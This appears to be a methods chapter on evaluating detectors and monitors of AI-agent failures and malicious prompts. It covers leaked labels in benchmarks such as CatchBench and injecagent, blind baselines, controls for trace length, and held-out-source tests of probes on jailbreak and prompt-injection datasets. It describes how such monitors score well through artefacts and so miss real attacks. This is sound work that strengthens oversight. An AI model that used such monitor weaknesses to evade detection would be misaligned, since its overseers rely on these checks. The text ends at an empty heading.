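The floor for ROC-AUC is 0.5. When the task is to name the step where a run went wrong, a random guess is right with probability 1/*n* in a run of *n* steps. This probability averages 0.120 over the 126 failed runs that CatchBench uses for this task.

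### One baseline for each suspicion

The next baselines come from the provenance record. For each feature that the construction process could have tied to the label, the tester writes the simplest rule that uses that feature to predict the label.

| What could leak | Simplest baseline | What it may read |
|---|---|---|
| Order of items in a list | Keep the first item, flag the rest | Positions only |
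| Position of the fault | Always name the same step | Step numbers only |
| Length | Flag runs on one side of a threshold | Number of steps |
| Vocabulary | Classifier on single words | The task description, without the agent's actions |
| Formatting | Rule on spacing, rounding or field names | The file with its contents masked |
| Metadata | Most common label for each value | Project, date or model name |

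The right-hand column matters most. A word classifier that reads a whole trace can see the behaviour, because the words may describe the misbehaviour itself. Length is a borderline case, since a fault can make a run longer or shorter.

Some of these baselines need training. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe the standard procedure in four steps:

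1. Choose which part of the input to use.
2. Reduce every training and test case to that part.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the reduced training cases.
4. Test it on the reduced test cases.

The third step, training a new model on cases with the agent's actions removed, is easy to skip. A model trained this way can learn whatever the rest of the case reveals. If someone instead runs the finished detector on these reduced cases, a poor score shows only that the detector handles incomplete cases badly.

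The tester then scores each baseline on each source, using the same measure and the same cases as for the detectors. Pinjari and Saint-Germain published such a baseline, a logistic regression on surface features, with AgentDrift.

The precautions a benchmark's builder took against leaked answers are a good source of ideas for baselines. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a program that generates questions to test whether an agent used only the evidence it was allowed to use. It tests agents, not detectors, but its questions could leak their answers in similar ways. The language model that words each question never receives the answer, and the program rejects wording that contains the answer, a document's identifier or a leading phrase. The program also limits how many questions concern any one person or type of event, balances the kinds of answer, and shuffles the order. Flynt says these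 controls reduce the chance of guessing an answer from such clues. Baselines that predict the answer from the person's name alone, or from the question's place in the file, would measure how much those clues still help.

Scoring a simple rule beside the detectors can also show what a more elaborate method is doing. On the 126 failed runs, a rule that ranks steps from first to last scores 0.159, the share of runs (20 of 126) whose labelled mistake is at the first step. One of the structural methods that Zhao and colleagues tested ranks steps by how many later steps depend on them. It produces the same ranking as the position rule in every run, so it also scores 0.159. The traces do not record dependencies, so the software treats each step as depending on all the steps before it. The earliest step therefore always has the most dependants, and the method can only reproduce the order of the steps.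 Two of the eleven language-model judges, Mistral-Small (0.135) and Nova-Micro (0.127), scored below the position rule, although the differences are small enough to be chance.

### The rule that keeps the first tool

The injecagent source is the clearest example of a leak in CatchBench. Suppose a configuration describes an assistant that reads a user's calendar. Its list of tools starts with the calendar reader, which it needs, followed by two excess tools, one for sending money and one for sending e-mail. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest gets all three right without using their names or the description of the job.

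The needed tool comes first in all 340 configurations, so the rule keeps the 340 needed capabilities and flags the 510 excess ones. Its F1 is therefore 1.000. The best real entrant, the language model Llama-3.3-70B acting as a judge, scores 0.990.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same rule on the other sources, and it did not score perfectly on any of them. They report its F1 on two. The counts in the table can be calculated from those scores because the rule always keeps exactly one capability per configuration.

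| | injecagent | crewai | n8n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities kept | 340 | 298 | 219 |
| Capabilities flagged | 510 | 300 | 331 |
| Flagged and excess | 510 | 99 | 20 |
| Excess but kept | 0 | 45 | 26 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| F1 of the rule | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.106 |
| Flag-everything floor | 0.750 | 0.388 | 0.154 |
| Llama judge | 0.990 | 0.518 | 0.362 |

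On n8n, the rule does worse than flagging everything. Capabilities listed first there are excess about twice as often (26 of 219, or 12%) as later ones (20 of 331, or 6%).

The crewai result is harder to interpret. A rule that flags every tool after the first, ignoring the job and the tools' names, scores 0.446, about the same as the 0.448 of the scanner that combines five hand-written rules. Developers may tend to list the most necessary tool first. But the rule also flags nothing in a configuration with only one tool, which could by itself improve its precision if single tools are seldom excess. A second baseline that keeps one tool at random and flags the rest would distinguish these explanations, because it has the same advantage on one-tool configurations but doesn't use the order of the tools.

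Shuffling each tool list would remove the leak from injecagent, and the effect can be calculated without running anything. The rule would keep the needed tool from a list of *n* with probability 1/*n*. It would still flag 510 capabilities, and its expected number of true positives would be 170 plus the sum of 1/*n* over all 340 configurations. Every list has at least two tools and the average is 2.5, so that sum lies between 136 and 170. The rule's expected F1 would then be between 0.60 and 0.67, below the floor of 0.75.

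The rule gets a perfect score on injecagent without knowing anything about the job. A high score there, including the judge's 0.990, therefore isn't evidence that a detector reasons about what a job needs.

The result does not show that the judge used the order. A judge that followed only the order would have made no errors, whereas an F1 of 0.990 implies about ten. The tool names are also strong clues. One hand-written rule ignores order, compares the task's subject with each tool's, and scores 0.957 on injecagent. The judge may have done something similar with more skill. It also scores 0.972 on the synthetic source, where the builders had shuffled the lists, though Zhao and colleagues warn that surface features identify the planted tools there too. The judge may well be good at this task, but these two sources are too easy to establish that.

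A builder who finds such a leak can shuffle the lists and rescore everything, or keep the source but stop counting it as evidence about detectors. Zhao and colleagues kept the original order in their release and report injecagent and synthetic as checks on construction. Of the other four sources, they regard only crewai and n8n as evidence about methods. Those two sources also have the weakest labels, because the judges agreed least on them.

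### A news corpus solved by its metadata

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a fake-news detection corpus that researchers had used for years and found a similar leak. The corpus contains 21,417 genuine articles, all from Reuters, and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Published classifiers often score above 0.98 on it. Verma used simple word-count classifiers to find out what those scores depend on.

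One baseline used only the "subject" field in the metadata and reached an F1 of 1.000. Genuine articles have one of two subject values and fake ones have one of six others, so any classifier that receives this field can label every article correctly without using the text.

The text also leaks the labels. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so a rule that flags every article without the tag would have an F1 of about 0.996, higher than the 0.9935 of a logistic regression trained on the uncleaned text. When Verma split the corpus at random without removing duplicates, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set.

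Removing the metadata, the agency's name and the duplicates only reduced the F1 from 0.9935 to 0.9814. The leaks could still have mattered a great deal, because many features in this corpus carry the same information and a classifier that loses one can use another. Verma tested this by deleting the individual words that the classifier weighted most heavily. Without the top 100, the F1 was 0.9600, and without the top 1,000 it was still 0.9263. The strongest words for genuine articles included "said" and the names of weekdays, which are typical of news agencies, while "video" and "Getty" were among the strongest for fake ones. A baseline that tests one word or field at a time would miss most of this difference in house style.

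Verma also trained the classifier on very small samples, because a task that requires real inference can seldom be learned from a few hundred examples. With 543 articles, 2% of the training set, the F1 was 0.9334. With 135 articles it was 0.6802, only slightly above the 0.63 obtained by flagging everything, since fake articles make up 46.1% of the cleaned corpus. The result with 543 articles is more informative, but it only suggests that the task doesn't require real inference. Some legitimate tasks, such as telling French from English, are also easy to learn from a few examples, and this classifier saw the whole article.

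Verma also checked the test program by shuffling the labels at random and rerunning the whole procedure, which gave a ROC-AUC of 0.4974, almost exactly chance. A clearly higher value would have pointed to a fault in the program, such as test labels getting into training. Shuffling cannot reveal an artefact in the data, because it breaks the link between the label and every feature, relevant or not. It can, however, help a tester who tries twenty baselines on a small source. One of them will probably beat the floor by luck, and repeating all twenty on shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by chance.

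### What a failed baseline leaves open

A blind baseline that succeeds proves that a leak exists, but failure doesn't rule one out, because the artefact may be visible only to a detector that reads the whole case. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with two altered versions of SNLI, a corpus of paired premises and hypotheses.

The first version contains three copies of every example, each with a different label, and replaces the premise with the name of that label. "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Contradiction" and once with "Neutral". A baseline that reads only the hypothesis gets the same input for all three labels, so it can't do better than one in three. A model that also reads the premise only needs to copy it. A baseline that reads only the premise would reveal this leak immediately.

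That baseline fails on the second version too. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), chosen so that the pair determines the label.

| Premise has | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

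Each row and each column contains every label once. Knowing only that the premise has an A, or only that the hypothesis has a B, therefore gives no information about the label, but knowing both determines it. Even a logistic regression given both code words could not predict the label from them unless it also had a feature for each pair, because it adds up the evidence from each word separately, and neither word provides any on its own.

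Real benchmarks are not deliberately built this way, so Feng and colleagues also looked for such leaks in the original SNLI. They trained BERT, then a standard language model, on three versions of the input. It was 70.1% accurate with the hypothesis alone, 74.6% with the hypothesis and the last noun of the premise, and 88.3% with the full input. With the extra noun, BERT solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. In one, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the noun is "camera". A person could not infer the correct label, contradiction, from "camera" alone, but the training data contained similar pairs in which someone smiles at a camera.

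They call this an artefact because a single noun looks useless to a person. That is convincing for the camera example, but less so for the one where the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A train may well be a toy, so the noun is some evidence. The 15% probably includes both shortcuts and partial evidence. The constructed datasets show the logical point more clearly.

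CatchBench has a leak of this kind in the coding runs with altered links between steps. Zhao and colleagues redirected a link in 82 runs and deleted one in another 106. The task is to name the altered step. A random guess is right 3.2% of the time, choosing by position is never right, and choosing the step with the most unusual number of links is right 4.5% of the time. But a simple rule finds all 188 altered steps, with no false alarms on the 188 unaltered copies, by checking whether each use of a file links to the previous use of that file. The rule has to compare a step's link with the earlier steps because no single property of the step identifies it as altered.

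None of the detectors that Zhao and colleagues tested on these runs found more than 31% of the altered steps, so none had fully exploited the leak. The researchers still refused to treat the scores as evidence about detectors. A future detector trained on such data could learn the rule and get a perfect score, and nobody could distinguish that score from one earned through real skill.

The same runs show that an average score can hide a leak. A baseline that picks steps with at least one link is right 7.8% of the time overall. It scores 17.3% on redirected links, against a floor of 2.9%, because the builders could only redirect a link that existed. It scores 0.5% on deleted links, against a floor of 3.5%, because removing the link often leaves the step with none. A score far below chance also requires information about the answer, so testers should look for scores well below the floor as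 well as above it.

No list of baselines can be complete. Feng and colleagues compare each baseline to a hypothesis about how a model might cheat, and point out that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a program that solves the task. They also warn against discarding every case that blind baselines solve. SWAG, a multiple-choice benchmark, used wrong answers selected to fool a group of such classifiers, but BERT, which read the full input, then solved it easily.

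### Plant a leak that the baseline must find

A baseline may also fail because it is too weak or its code has a bug. To check for this with a positive control, the tester adds a known artefact to a copy of the benchmark and runs the baseline again. If the score does not rise, the baseline's earlier failure is not evidence that the original data are clean.

Suppose a baseline that reads only timestamps scores a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on 100 bad and 100 benign traces. If the tester rounds the timestamps in every bad trace in a copy of the data, the score should rise to 1. A weaker leak tests the baseline's limits better. If the tester instead rounds the timestamps in 60 of the bad traces and 40 of the benign ones, the best possible ROC-AUC is 0.5 + (0.60 − 0.40)/2, or 0.60. If the baseline can't detect this weaker leak, its score of 0.5 on the original data rules out only stronger ones.

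Zhao and colleagues needed positive controls when they built a second set of planted faults to avoid the broken links. This time they replaced one identifier in a tool call, such as an order number, with a real one from another run, and then worked out the links afresh from the edited trace. They ran six baselines on 614 such faults, each looking for a different trace of the editing:

| Baseline looks for | Score above chance on the real faults | Finds a planted artefact? |
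|---|---|---|
| Unusual format | within 0.05 | yes, 0.529 above chance |
| Altered structure | within 0.05 | yes, 0.393 above chance |
| Position | within 0.05 | yes, 0.379 above chance |
| Field name | within 0.05 | not shown |
| Tool used | within 0.05 | not shown |
| Edit distance between strings | 0.034 | not shown |

All six baselines stayed within the margin that Zhao and colleagues had set, but only three had been shown to detect the kind of artefact they were meant to find. The edit-distance baseline, which came closest to the margin, was not one of those three. Zhao and colleagues therefore recorded the question of leaks as undetermined. They add that they had adjusted the planting procedure while looking at these same baselines, so a future pass would need a fixed procedure and new data.

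They also ran an oracle, a program that checks directly for the planted fault and so should find it every time. An early version of their scoring code listed the candidate steps from the edited trace, which left out the true step. Every method then scored zero, and the code marked all six baselines as failing their checks. They found the bug because the oracle had scored zero too.

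## Control for trace length and other by-products

A blind baseline may show that the number of steps in a run predicts whether the run failed. A detector that reads the whole trace also has access to that number, so part of its score may come from length alone. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of detectors for hallucinations (false statements by language models), found that simple statistics on answer length often matched or outperformed more sophisticated methods.

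The incremental gain measures what the richer features add. The tester fits one model on length alone and another on length plus the richer features, scores both on the same held-out cases, and subtracts:

gain = AUC(length + richer features) − AUC(length)

Medical statisticians make the same comparison when they assess a new disease marker. As *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* explains, they compare a model that has the established markers with one that also has the new marker. Comparing the new marker with the old ones would not show whether it adds anything to them.

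*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives an example from SWE-agent, a coding agent. Trace length alone predicted failure with an AUC of 0.659. Structural features, such as how often the agent repeats a cycle of actions, reached 0.790, and adding length to them did not raise the AUC. The paper concludes that the signal is structural, but that holds only if no other model using length alone could exceed 0.659. Adding length would also make no difference if the structural features already contained the same information.

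### Why a straight line is a weak control

The usual control is a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of failure *p* from the number of steps *n*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *n*

Each extra step raises the estimated risk if *b* is positive and lowers it if *b* is negative, so the model cannot represent a corpus in which very short and very long runs both tend to fail.

Agents can fail in both long runs and short ones. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, 44% of SWE-agent's failed runs were stuck in a loop of edits and had a typical length of 99, while the other 56% ended cleanly at a typical length of 29. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, found that the hallucination rate fell and then rose as answers got longer. Hallucinations appeared in 59.1% of the shortest fifth of answers, 34.6% of the next fifth, and then 74.7%, 92.9% and 97.3%. The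 rate for the shortest fifth was high partly because one model, BiomedCLIP, gave short answers.

An invented corpus of 300 runs shows how such a curve distorts the gain.

| Length | Failed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 20 |
| Medium | 20 | 80 |
| Long | 80 | 20 |

Ranking these runs by length gives an AUC of exactly 0.5. A detector that scored runs only by how far their length is from medium would rank the short and long runs above the medium ones and have an AUC of 0.78. It would beat the straight-line control by 0.28, although it uses no information except length.

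A spline fixes this by splitting the range of lengths into a few stretches, fitting a cubic curve to each, and joining the curves smoothly, so the estimated risk can fall and then rise again. In the example, a spline on length alone would also reach 0.78, and the detector's gain would disappear. The comparison is matched when both models contain the same spline and differ only in the richer features.

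Something similar happened with real traces. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, a solo paper by the first author of CatchBench, tested whether dependencies, the links from a step to the earlier steps it relied on, help to predict failure. The control was a linear model of run size, which consisted of four counts (steps, tool calls, decisions and agents). The richer features were four summaries of the links:

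- density, the number of links per step
- depth, the length of the longest chain of links
- blast, the largest share of the run that relies directly on one step
- audit, the largest share of the run that one step relies on

On the SWE-Gym coding runs, these features raised the AUC by 0.142, to 0.804. Zhao then replaced the real links with a chain that joined each step to the one before it, whatever the log contained. A run of *n* steps then has *n* − 1 links, so its density is 1 − 1/*n*, and the other three summaries also depend only on *n*. With features from this chain, the model reached an AUC of 0.827, higher than with the real links. When Zhao added 1/*n* and log *n* to the control, the gain from the real links fell from +0.142 to −0.006.

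### The same features against two controls

Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison in CatchBench with a matched spline. They used the 376 SWE-Gym runs, half of them failures, and the 660 customer-service runs from tau-bench. They trained each model on four-fifths of the runs, scored it on the rest, and rotated the held-out fifth until every run had a score.

| Corpus | Control | Size alone | Size and dependencies | Gain (95% interval) |
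|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Linear | 0.655 | 0.803 | +0.147 (+0.080 to +0.214) |
| SWE-Gym | Spline | 0.824 | 0.818 | −0.005 (−0.026 to +0.015) |
| tau-bench | Linear | 0.616 | 0.662 | +0.046 (−0.005 to +0.098) |
| tau-bench | Spline | 0.629 | 0.674 | +0.045 (+0.008 to +0.083) |

On SWE-Gym, a curve fitted to run size alone scores 0.824, higher than the linear model that also has the dependency features. A graph neural network that the researchers adapted from a published detector scores slightly lower, at 0.816, though they give no interval for the difference. The network would have seemed much better if it had been compared only with the linear control, which scores 0.655.

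The spline result leaves open whether dependency features help on SWE-Gym. Its interval includes zero, but a gain much above 0.015 would be hard to reconcile with it. The interval also treats the fitted models as fixed, so it omits the variation that retraining would cause. With boosted trees, another flexible kind of model, the dependency features added 0.039 on SWE-Gym, so the answer there still depends on the choice of model.

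The tau-bench gain is smaller but more stable. Run size predicts little there, so fitting a curve instead of a straight line changes little, and the gain with boosted trees is similar, at 0.049. But the random split could put different models' attempts at the same tau-bench task in both the training and the test data. When Zhao kept all attempts at a task together, the gain over the linear control fell to 0.028. The same change turned a gain of 0.085 on a set of SWE-agent runs into a loss of 0.011.

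Zhao and colleagues chose the flexible control after seeing the linear results, and they call the analysis exploratory. A researcher who can choose a control after seeing the data can keep trying until a gain appears or disappears. Here the choice weakened a result that Zhao had already published, so it is less likely that they picked the control to get the result they wanted. Still, a test on a new corpus with the control fixed in advance would be better evidence.

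They also ran the two controls on two further corpora to see how much of the linear gain would disappear under the spline. They fixed the rule for interpreting the results beforehand. One corpus contains 600 runs by OpenHands, a coding agent, and the other contains 128 runs from ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Corpus | Linear gain | Spline gain | Linear minus spline (95% interval) |
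|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | −0.001 | +0.006 | −0.007 (−0.014 to +0.001) |
| ScienceWorld | +0.068 | +0.055 | +0.013 (−0.049 to +0.080) |

The paper treats the OpenHands and ScienceWorld results as unresolved. OpenHands had no linear gain for the spline to remove. ScienceWorld kept most of its gain with the spline, and the interval for the spline gain just excludes zero (+0.0005 to +0.115). But with only 128 runs, the data are compatible with the spline removing all of the linear gain or none of it. The OpenHands corpus is also not fully independent of the SWE-Gym runs, which came from the same agent framework but used a different model and different software issues.

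Length is only one by-product of a run. In *GRADE*, adding counts of reads, writes and resources to the linear control reduced the SWE-Gym gain from 0.142 to 0.012 and the tau-bench gain from 0.046 to 0.018. Zhao also built counterfeit dependencies that kept the number of links from each step but changed which earlier steps they led to. Zhao had predicted that the real links would do better, but the difference in AUC ranged from −0.007 to +0.011 across six corpora, and none was significant after correction for multiple tests. Two of the four features could not change under this rewiring, which limits what the test could detect. Still, the gain on tau-bench may come from how many earlier steps each step uses rather than which ones.

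### Comparing runs of the same length

Stratified matching controls for length without assuming that its effect follows a particular curve. ROC-AUC compares every bad run with every benign one. A tester can instead group runs of equal length into strata and compare only bad and benign runs within the same stratum. Both runs in each pair then have the same length, so length cannot help to rank them.

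Zhao and colleagues did this for GAAN, an off-the-shelf detector that looks for unusual graphs. Its results vary with its random starting settings, so they tested it twenty times on SWE-Gym and got a mean AUC of 0.774. Its scores correlated at −0.736 with the number of nodes in a run's graph, a measure of the run's size, so it tended to give smaller runs higher scores. The failed runs in this sample are the shorter ones.

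Only 224 of the 376 runs had the same node count as a run with the opposite outcome. Within these groups with equal node counts, GAAN's mean AUC was 0.652, with a 95% interval of 0.571 to 0.734 across the random starts. GAAN therefore ranks failures above successes of the same size somewhat better than chance.

Matching, however, uses only 262 of the 35,344 (188 × 188) pairs of a failed and a successful run in the full sample. The interval covers the random starts but not the choice of those 262 pairs, so the uncertainty about new runs is larger than the interval indicates. The 152 runs left out also differ from the rest, because each has a size at which every run in the sample had the same outcome. If a detector is especially good or bad on very short runs, the matched score may not show it.

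The fall from 0.774 to 0.652 therefore combines the effect of controlling for size with the effect of changing the sample. Scoring GAAN on every pair among the 224 runs, whatever their sizes, would separate the two effects.

Wider strata keep more cases but control for length less strictly. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided model outputs into four equal groups by length and compared its proposed detector with a language-model judge in each. The detector scored higher in all four, for example 0.966 to 0.894 in the shortest group. But outputs in the longest group ranged from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the results within it. Among the longest tenth of the outputs, the detector still led by 0.865 to 0.803, but with 31 cases the difference was too uncertain to interpret.

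### When length is a symptom of failure

Controlling for length can remove real evidence. Suppose a detector counts repeated edits to find agents stuck in a loop, and every long run in the corpus is such a loop. Length predicts failure as well as the count does, so the detector's incremental gain over length is zero, even though it has found the actual fault. The zero gain means this corpus gives no reason to prefer the detector to a step counter, but it doesn't show that the detector works by counting steps.

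How far length is a symptom of failure depends on why runs differ in length, and the evidence on coding agents is mixed. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed runs were longer for all three agents it studied. On one benchmark, failures took around 20 more steps than successes for OpenHands and SWE-agent, and 49 more for Prometheus. In the SWE-Gym sample in CatchBench, failed runs are shorter. If length were a reliable symptom of failure, the direction of the difference should not change so easily between samples.

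Task difficulty explains part of the disagreement. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 software tasks. Each agent's failures tended to be longer than its own successes, but they also included more of the hard tasks. When they compared different agents on the same task, failed runs tended to be shorter. This second comparison controls for difficulty but introduces differences between agents, since a stronger agent may run more tests before it finishes. Neither comparison isolates the effect of failure on length.

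In one of their examples, two agents attempted the same one-line repair and took 37 and 36 steps. The successful one made a single edit and ran several checks. The other edited the file many times, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. A detector that judges behaviour should separate these runs easily, but one that counts steps would have only a one-step difference to use.

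A tester can therefore treat length differently according to its origin.

| What determines the length | Example | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's behaviour | It loops or gives up early | Keep length as evidence, and report the gain over it |
| The task | A harder bug needs more steps | Compare runs on the same task |
| The settings of the run | A step limit stops the agent | Compare runs with the same limit |
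| The choice of cases | The builder keeps only part of the failures | Draw the sample again |
| The scoring procedure | The tester cuts each trace at a fraction of its final length | Cut every trace after the same number of steps |

The last row applies to the early-warning test in CatchBench, which scores detectors on the first quarter of each run. A 40-step run is cut at step 10 and an 80-step run at step 20, so the number of visible steps reveals the final length, which a monitor could not know during a live run. At this cutoff, a spline on run size alone scores 0.794 on SWE-Gym. The dependency features add 0.101 to the linear control but only 0.005 (interval −0.010 to +0.020) to the spline. Zhao and colleagues warn that a good score on a partial trace does not show that the detector could raise a timely alarm in real use.

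Selection may also have affected trace lengths in their SWE-Gym sample, because they did not draw its failures at random. Comparing the lengths of the 188 failures they kept with those of the 2,053 they left out would show whether the sample is typical. If random draws of 188 failures are no shorter than the successes, selection produced the link between length and failure, and a detector should get no credit for using it. If the draws are as short as the 188 they kept, selection within the batch is not the cause, and the next step is to compare failed and successful runs on the same tasks. That requires new runs, because the sample contains only one attempt at each task.

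## Hold out whole sources

Blind baselines and length controls find only the leaks that a tester thought to look for. To catch others, the tester can score the detector on cases that someone else built by a different method. Artefacts such as rounded timestamps and fixed tool orders come from one builder's procedure, so they will usually be absent from another builder's data, or unrelated to the label, even if nobody has noticed them.

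### Three ways to split a corpus

| Split | What the tester keeps out of training | What test and training cases still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual cases | Tasks, templates, generator, selection rule, label process |
| By task or template | All cases built on the same task or template | Generator, selection rule, label process |
| Leave one source out | Every case from one source | Only what separate builders have in common |

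Keeping all attempts at a task on the same side of the split, as Zhao did with the tau-bench runs, stops a detector from gaining by learning which tasks tend to fail. But a script that rounds the timestamps of every case it edits will do so across all tasks and templates. A detector that looks only at timestamps would therefore score perfectly whether the cases were split by task or by template. It would fail only on cases from a source that the script had never touched.

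### The procedure

Suppose a corpus has *K* sources. For each source in turn, the tester takes these steps:

1. Remove every case in that source from the data for building the detector.
2. Choose the features, settings and prompt wording using only the other *K* − 1 sources. To compare options, leave out each of those sources in turn, train on the rest, and keep the option with the best average score on the omitted sources.
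3. Choose the alarm threshold from the scores on those omitted sources.
4. Retrain on all *K* − 1 sources with the chosen settings.
5. Score the removed source once, and change nothing afterwards.

Step 2 leaves out whole sources because a random split at that stage would favour options that rely on the training sources' artefacts. With six sources and ten options, choosing the settings takes 6 × 5 × 10 = 300 training runs, and the final detectors take six more. That many runs is practical for a logistic regression, but anyone fine-tuning a language model will have to compare fewer options.

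The threshold has to come from the training sources because people who install a detector seldom have labelled cases of their own. If the tester sets it on the held-out source, so that exactly 1% of the benign cases there raise an alarm, the measured recall depends on labels that the user usually won't have.

Some sources contain only positive cases, so you can measure recall on them but not a false-positive rate or an AUC. Testers sometimes pool the scores from all *K* detectors and calculate one AUC instead. Many of the pairs this AUC compares then consist of a positive case scored by one detector and a negative case scored by another, and a score of 0.4 may not mean the same thing for both detectors.

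### Eighteen datasets of prompts

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin applied leave-one-source-out to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) and instructions hidden in e-mails or tool results. The detectors were linear probes (logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message). The size of the effect may differ for agent traces, because these detectors classify prompts, which are labelled by whether the input contains an attack, regardless of what an agent then did.

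Two of the datasets use the same system prompt, so Fomin merged them and held out each of 17 sources in turn. The table compares the pooled AUC from these runs with the AUC from ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the cases at random.

| Model that supplies the activations | Random split | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
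| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest model differ by 16.9. All four probes look nearly perfect under the random split, too close to choose between, but the held-out scores separate them clearly.

Six of the datasets have an official test set. These test sets were no better than random splits, because they come from the same source as the official training sets. The table gives the Llama probe's accuracy on each, and its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training.

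| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset held out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracies for a dataset come from different samples of it, and the deepset test set has only 116 prompts, so small gaps between them mean little. A large gap could arise in a dataset like Mosscap, which consists of attempts to extract a password. Every case includes the same system prompt with the same password, so a probe trained on other Mosscap cases could classify a new one just by recognising that text.

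Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Eleven of the 17 sources contain only malicious or only benign prompts, so knowing the dataset is often enough to know the label. A rule that ignored the text and scored each prompt by its dataset's share of malicious prompts would have an AUC of 0.97, calculated from the published dataset sizes and proportions. The probes' near-perfect scores under the random split are only 0.02 to 0.03 higher.

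The average gap in accuracy was still 12.5 points on five datasets that contain a real mixture of labels, so single-label datasets do not fully explain the gap.

The pooled gaps may exaggerate the loss, because each held-out score comes from a different probe. The best threshold for each dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that the probes' scales differ. But for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer to read by comparing held-out accuracy. This probably made those models' held-out scores a little too high, and the gaps too small.

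An average also hides how unpredictable the result for a single source can be. When InjecAgent was held out, the Llama-3.1-8B probe caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks and the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none, although the two probes scored almost the same under the random split.

### The retention metric

To find features that might be shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on an average token. A logistic regression on these features gives each one a weight. Let *w*ⱼ be the weight of feature *j* with every dataset in training, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset *i* is left out. The feature's retention is the smallest ratio over all the datasets:

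*r*ⱼ = minᵢ *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.1 when datasets A, B and C are left out in turn. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.05, and the feature's retention is the lowest of these, 0.05. The feature counted as a sign of malice almost entirely because of dataset C. A negative retention means that leaving out at least one dataset reversed the feature's meaning.

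Fomin flagged a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. This rule flagged 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights for Llama (28%) and 22 of 50 for Gemma (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama it would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with a cutoff of 0.7.

Eight of Llama's 14 flagged features were active about as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones, so a simple frequency check would have cast doubt on them. The other six were much more active on malicious prompts and looked like good attack detectors. One of these kept only 3% of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

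A feature that responds to a real attack can still have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool results, a feature that recognises them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. High retention does not prove that a feature is relevant either, because an artefact common to many datasets remains when any one of them is removed.

The flagged features did not account for the drop either. Deleting all 14 changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Seven standard corrections, such as reweighting the datasets, changed held-out accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst correction removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. It raised accuracy on one set of e-mail attacks by 21.4 points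 but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4, so some of what identifies a dataset also helps to identify an attack.

### The same test on agent traces

For *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) collected 9,487 traces from six agent-safety benchmarks and trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-4B as it read each trace. In one experiment, they trained on part of every benchmark. In the other, they trained on five benchmarks and tested on the sixth. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe traces.

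| Benchmark | All six in training | This benchmark held out |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 0.950 | 0.854 |
| TraceSafe | 0.775 | 0.417 |
| ATBench | 0.935 | 0.598 |
| ASSEBench | 0.852 | 0.735 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 0.679 | 0.562 |
| AgentDojo | 0.651 | 0.588 |
| Mean | 0.807 | 0.626 |

A version that combines several layers fell from 0.862 to 0.657. On TraceSafe, where 48% of the traces are unsafe, the held-out probe scored below the macro-F1 of about 0.50 that tossing a coin would give, so what it had learned from the other five benchmarks didn't help there.

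The probe's average was still slightly higher than the 0.611 of AgentDoG, the best of the published detectors that Jiao and Anderson ran on the same traces. A buyer who compared that score with the probe's 0.807 would expect a much bigger improvement than the probe is likely to deliver on traces from a new source.

### What a drop can mean

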